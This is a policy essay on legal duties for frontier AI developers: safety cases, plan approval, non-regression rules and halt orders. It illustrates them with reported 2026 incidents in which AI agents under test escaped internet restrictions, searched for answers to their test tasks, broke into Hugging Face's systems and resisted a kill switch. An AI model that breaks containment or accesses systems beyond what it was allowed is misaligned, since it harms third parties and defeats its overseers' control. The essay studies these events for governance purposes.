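Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. They searched for solutions to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

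Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

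### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for decisions to develop or deploy AI systems.

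A plan sets out what a company will do, whereas a safety case is an evidence-based argument that what it has done is enough for the next step. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual arguments: that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The biology test described earlier could support the first argument, but it doesn't measure what a model would try to do unprompted.

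Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior leaders would also review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

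That last rule would not have prevented the July incident, because staff did respond to the June alert and decided to let the test continue. The guidelines might not have applied anyway. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing.

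OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks carrying out the whole list would put developers far ahead of present practice but still wouldn't prove a sufficiently advanced system safe. By November OpenAI had gone somewhat further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

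A law could require a developer both to write a plan every year and to complete a safety case before each large training run, before staff use the model and before release.

### Which developers, and at what stage

The American state laws require a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Supporters of such a threshold cite the cost of lawyers, auditors and compliance staff. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that the largest developers can absorb these costs more easily than others, and that the regulation they called for in September would serve their interests.

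A company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can probably afford to write a plan. A threshold based on compute alone would also cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue. To ease the burden, legislators could phase in the duty, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for climate plans, starting with the developers that train the largest models.

A duty that covered only released models would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The framework applies to models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they get around oversight.

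Alternatively, the duty could apply from the start of training, but only when a frontier model can run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Without that limit, researchers could fairly object that they run many small experiments, including experiments on safety, and can't write a safety case for each. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it suspended work after the incident, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

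### What the plan contains, and how strictly it binds

The table applies the climate plan's main elements to the hypothetical developer with the biology test. It uses an obligation of result for outcomes the company controls and an obligation of means for those it does not.

| Element | Example | Effort or result |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Each way a model could cause severe harm, including while staff are testing it | Result for dangers that the law names, effort for finding others |
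| Thresholds | A rise of 20 percentage points in amateurs' success, with a rule for inconclusive tests | Result: test before every new stage |
| Dated safeguards | By December 2027, staff can stop any run within 30 minutes | Result |
| Research | Making models reliably refuse dangerous requests | Effort |
| Budget | Money, staff and computing power for each item | Result: spend it, or publish the reason |
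| Responsible people | One director for the plan, and one person who can stop each run | Result |

A developer that spent its research budget without solving the problem would be in breach only if it then moved to a stage for which the plan required the missing safeguard. The duty would therefore be stricter than Article 22, under which a steelmaker could have kept making steel even if its new technology failed.

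A budget is an imperfect measure because a developer can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work, and spending more does not necessarily make a model safer. But a safeguard with no funding is unlikely to be ready on time, and an auditor can discover the lack of funding long before the deadline.

Naming responsible people is easy, yet Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described a dedicated risk officer in detail. The OpenAI guidelines would give vetoes to senior managers. Zvi would also give them to the board and members of the technical staff, so that people at more than one level of the company could object. More vetoes mean more delays, and a manager who faces personal penalties may avoid putting doubts in writing. The law could protect managers who make honest mistakes and penalise those who conceal a warning or overrule it without giving reasons.

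It is harder to decide how strictly the law should treat a developer whose model escapes from a test. One commentator quoted by Zvi says that training should go ahead only if the developer can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses. Zvi would accept some risk of damage if the developer could easily pay for it and did, but not if the damage might be unlimited. A developer could object to a guarantee because OpenAI's agents used flaws nobody had known about, and an obligation of result would sometimes penalise a careful developer. There is still a good case for such an obligation here, because the developer chooses to run the test and the company it might harm has no say.

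### The outside standard

If developers write their own thresholds, a careless developer can set them too high. A legislature could instead impose a general duty of care and leave the details to the courts. AI Central reports that negotiators in the US Senate were drafting a bill of this kind in September, which would require developers to minimise catastrophic risks and submit to federal assessments. A general duty covers dangers that nobody listed, but courts may be unable to say how much it requires. In the Shell case, the Dutch appeal court recognised a duty but had this difficulty.

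On 30 November, OpenAI suggested that the industry agree on a common series of capability levels, and that each developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass the next level. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first level would focus on whether the developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour.

To measure capability, OpenAI proposed using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

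PP = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of pieces and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model has a lower figure.

This is the closest equivalent in the AI proposals to a tonne of CO2, but it measures general ability rather than danger. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

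A law could use perplexity to decide when a developer has to run more specific tests, such as the one for biology, but somebody would still have to write those tests. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's call for international standards that define good evidence and set baselines for safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. These companies know more about the subject than any government does, but they would be writing rules for themselves and their competitors. A government could treat their drafts as advice and adopt the final version itself, much as the European Commission does with EFRAG's advice on sustainability reporting.

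### Rules for weakening the plan

A developer should be able to strengthen its plan immediately. For changes that weaken the plan, the law could adopt the non-regression rule suggested earlier, which fixes a model's thresholds when its training begins. The law could also extend this rule to safeguards and require developers to publish a log of every change. Stelling and colleagues observe that without such logs, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate correction from a weaker commitment.

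The argument against the rule is that a test may turn out to be bad. If the biology tasks were so easy that a textbook was enough, a fixed threshold would delay a harmless model. The law could allow an exception when a reviewer agrees that the replacement protects the public at least as well. The timing of changes also matters. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards, but another company could relax its standards at the same point.

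A strict non-regression rule may also lead developers to promise less. Anthropic's current policy includes a safety roadmap that the company can change, though it intends to avoid making it less ambitious. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the whole policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Under the rule, Anthropic might remove the ambitious parts of the roadmap. The law could prevent this by requiring minimum contents and applying the rule only to them. Developers could then still announce more ambitious goals without being bound by them.

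### Who reads the plan

A completeness review would need only a small office with a checklist. The office would catch a plan that had no budget or named no director, but it would approve one with a threshold that no model could reach. Officials reviewing plans for adequacy could reject that threshold, but only if they understood the tests. Jackson and colleagues think regulators are better placed than courts to define the path a company should follow. That seems at least as true for AI, because a regulator can talk to engineers all year, while a judge sees one dispute at a time.

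Officials who approve a plan take on some responsibility for it. If an approved safeguard fails, the developer will say the government accepted it. The law could state that approval is no defence against a claim for damage.

Outside specialists could do much of the technical work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its models from inside the company. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September.

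OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are reasonable for a public report, but a regulator should not depend on reports restricted in this way. A law could entitle assessors to send the regulator their full findings, including what employees told them.

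The public version of a plan could contain the thresholds, dates, budget totals, responsible people, change log and a summary of each safety case. Only the regulator would receive the test questions, security details and any unfixed weaknesses. Incidents need faster disclosure. A developer that suspects its model has entered another company's systems should have to warn that company within hours, even before confirming it.

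### From an order to revise to a halt

The mildest useful remedy is an order to correct the plan by a set date, like the one the Paris court gave TotalEnergies. Such an order suits a missing budget or an incomplete list of risks, while a fine is more appropriate when the developer has already broken a promise. Neither helps much if a model is about to cause harm.

The regulator would therefore need the power to stop a particular test, training run or release until the developer fixed a stated problem. A halt gives competitors time to catch up, and an official who misreads the evidence could seriously harm a company. The law could limit these risks by making orders expire after a short time unless the regulator renews them, and by giving developers a quick appeal.

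Developers have shown that they can stop work. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around the company's internet restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, InfoCom reports. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient, so an order to halt would often enforce a condition the developer had already accepted in principle.

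Without a plan duty, officials have to improvise. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. Zvi does not know whether the case has merit. To grant the request, a judge would have to choose the third party and decide what it should check, whereas a plan duty would specify both in advance.

### Three models in three cases

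These choices produce duties of very different strength:

- **Publish a plan.** The developer must publish a complete plan and be truthful about it, but may depart from it.
- **Follow your own plan.** The developer must also carry out the plan, whose content it largely chooses. California's law is of this type.
- **Follow an approved plan.** An outside body must find the plan adequate before the developer begins the work it covers, and must approve any weakening.

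The hypothetical developer's 2028 model raised amateurs' success by 24 points, and the outside team has not yet tried to defeat its safeguards. A week before launch, the developer weakens its plan by raising its threshold from 20 points to 30.

If the developer only has to publish a plan, it can launch the model on time. Under California's deadline for publishing changes, it could wait until 23 days after the launch to explain the new threshold. Readers could then compare the two versions of the plan, but the model would already be on sale.

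If a developer loosens a risk threshold in its plan a week before a launch that the old threshold would have barred, a duty to follow the plan does not prevent the launch, because the developer is following the plan as it now stands. If the law also includes a non-regression rule, which bars developers from weakening their plans, the old threshold still applies and the launch is a breach. Somebody would still have to notice the change and get an order within the week, or seek a penalty afterwards.

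If the plan needs approval, the new threshold takes effect only when the reviewer accepts it, so the launch has to wait. The developer can still win approval by showing that its test exaggerated the danger. The developer, its customers and perhaps ministers may put heavy pressure on the reviewer, which is a reason to require the reviewer to publish its decision.

**Tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability.** The developer's 2027 model had a measured effect of 12 points, but the true effect could have been between about zero and 25. Under a duty to publish, the developer must describe its test beforehand and report the result honestly. It can release the model without safeguards and has no further duty unless its statements were misleading.

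If a developer has a duty to follow its own plan, the plan's wording can determine whether it may release a model after inconclusive tests. A plan that requires safeguards when the measured effect reaches 20 points would allow the release, while a plan that requires them unless the developer can rule out an effect of 20 points would make it wait. A company that expects inconclusive tests has an obvious reason to choose the first wording.

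A reviewer could refuse to approve that wording, and the developer would then have to finish its safeguards before release or repeat the test with more volunteers. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to about 6 to 18 points, and the model could go on sale without the extra safeguards. If later evidence showed that the test had missed something, the reviewer could reopen the approval. The main cost to developers would be larger tests.

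**Agents under test reach real systems.** The table applies the three models to the events of 2026, as if each had been law since the start of the year.

| | Publish a plan | Follow your own plan | Follow an approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first escape in May | Publish how the company isolates models | Isolate them as promised | Give a reviewer evidence that the isolation works, and have another safeguard in case it fails |
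| After the alerts of 27 June and 5 July | Nothing more | Stop the tests only if the plan requires it | Stop the tests, report to the regulator and restart only with its consent |
| After the attack on Hugging Face | Correct any misleading statement about safeguards | Face a penalty for any broken promise | Warn the victim, revise the plan and wait for approval before similar tests |

None of the three would certainly have prevented the attack. A reviewer who examined OpenAI's isolation in April might have approved it, because nobody yet knew about some of the flaws. Approval would have mattered most between 5 and 7 July, when OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing. A regulator would probably have asked how the agents had taken over the internal service and what else they had been doing, which might have alerted senior staff to the message board.

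Even then, the regulator would have depended on OpenAI to report the alert and describe it accurately. An internal team had seen signs of the problem in late May, but the information did not reach the leaders who needed it. A duty to report unexplained internet access would have to bind the company as a whole, so that it could not claim not to know something its staff had noticed.

AI Central objects that audits, duties of care and embedded evaluators concern a company's procedures and market access, while the July incident was an engineering failure. That is a fair criticism of the first two models, since neither requires a particular standard of isolation. It applies less to an approved plan if the law requires the reviewer to judge the isolation of AI models.

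### Regulators' expertise and paper compliance

Approval of a plan means little unless the approving body can assess it well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as controlling how companies deploy AI and sharing reports of incidents and near misses. These results give little reason to think that most governments could review a frontier developer's safety case next year, although some may have expertise that they don't publicise.

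The regulator could prepare to judge whether plans were adequate while a weaker duty was in force. For the first two years, it might check plans for completeness and observe outside assessors at work, and it could charge developers the cost, as New York does. It would then begin judging adequacy where the evidence was strongest, such as the protection of model weights, and leave the hardest questions about models' intentions until later. However, frontier models may become much more dangerous during those two years, so the regulator would need the power from the start to halt dangerous work.

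The other common objection is that companies will produce excellent documents and carry on as before. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in October, argues that the problem is culture. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his complaint that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, and with far less redundancy than nuclear engineers or airlines would accept. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that determined people can get around any reasonable set of rules. American food inspectors had a similar problem when they could do little more than read companies' paperwork.

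Inspectors can make this harder by testing what a company does as well as reading what it has written. Robinson cites a case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. In November, OpenAI disclosed a newer system that it says can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An inspector could arrive unannounced, give the order and time the cutoff. The inspector could also ask for the written dissents that OpenAI's guidelines call for before each training run. If a company had recorded no dissents across twenty large training runs, the inspector would have good reason to interview the staff.
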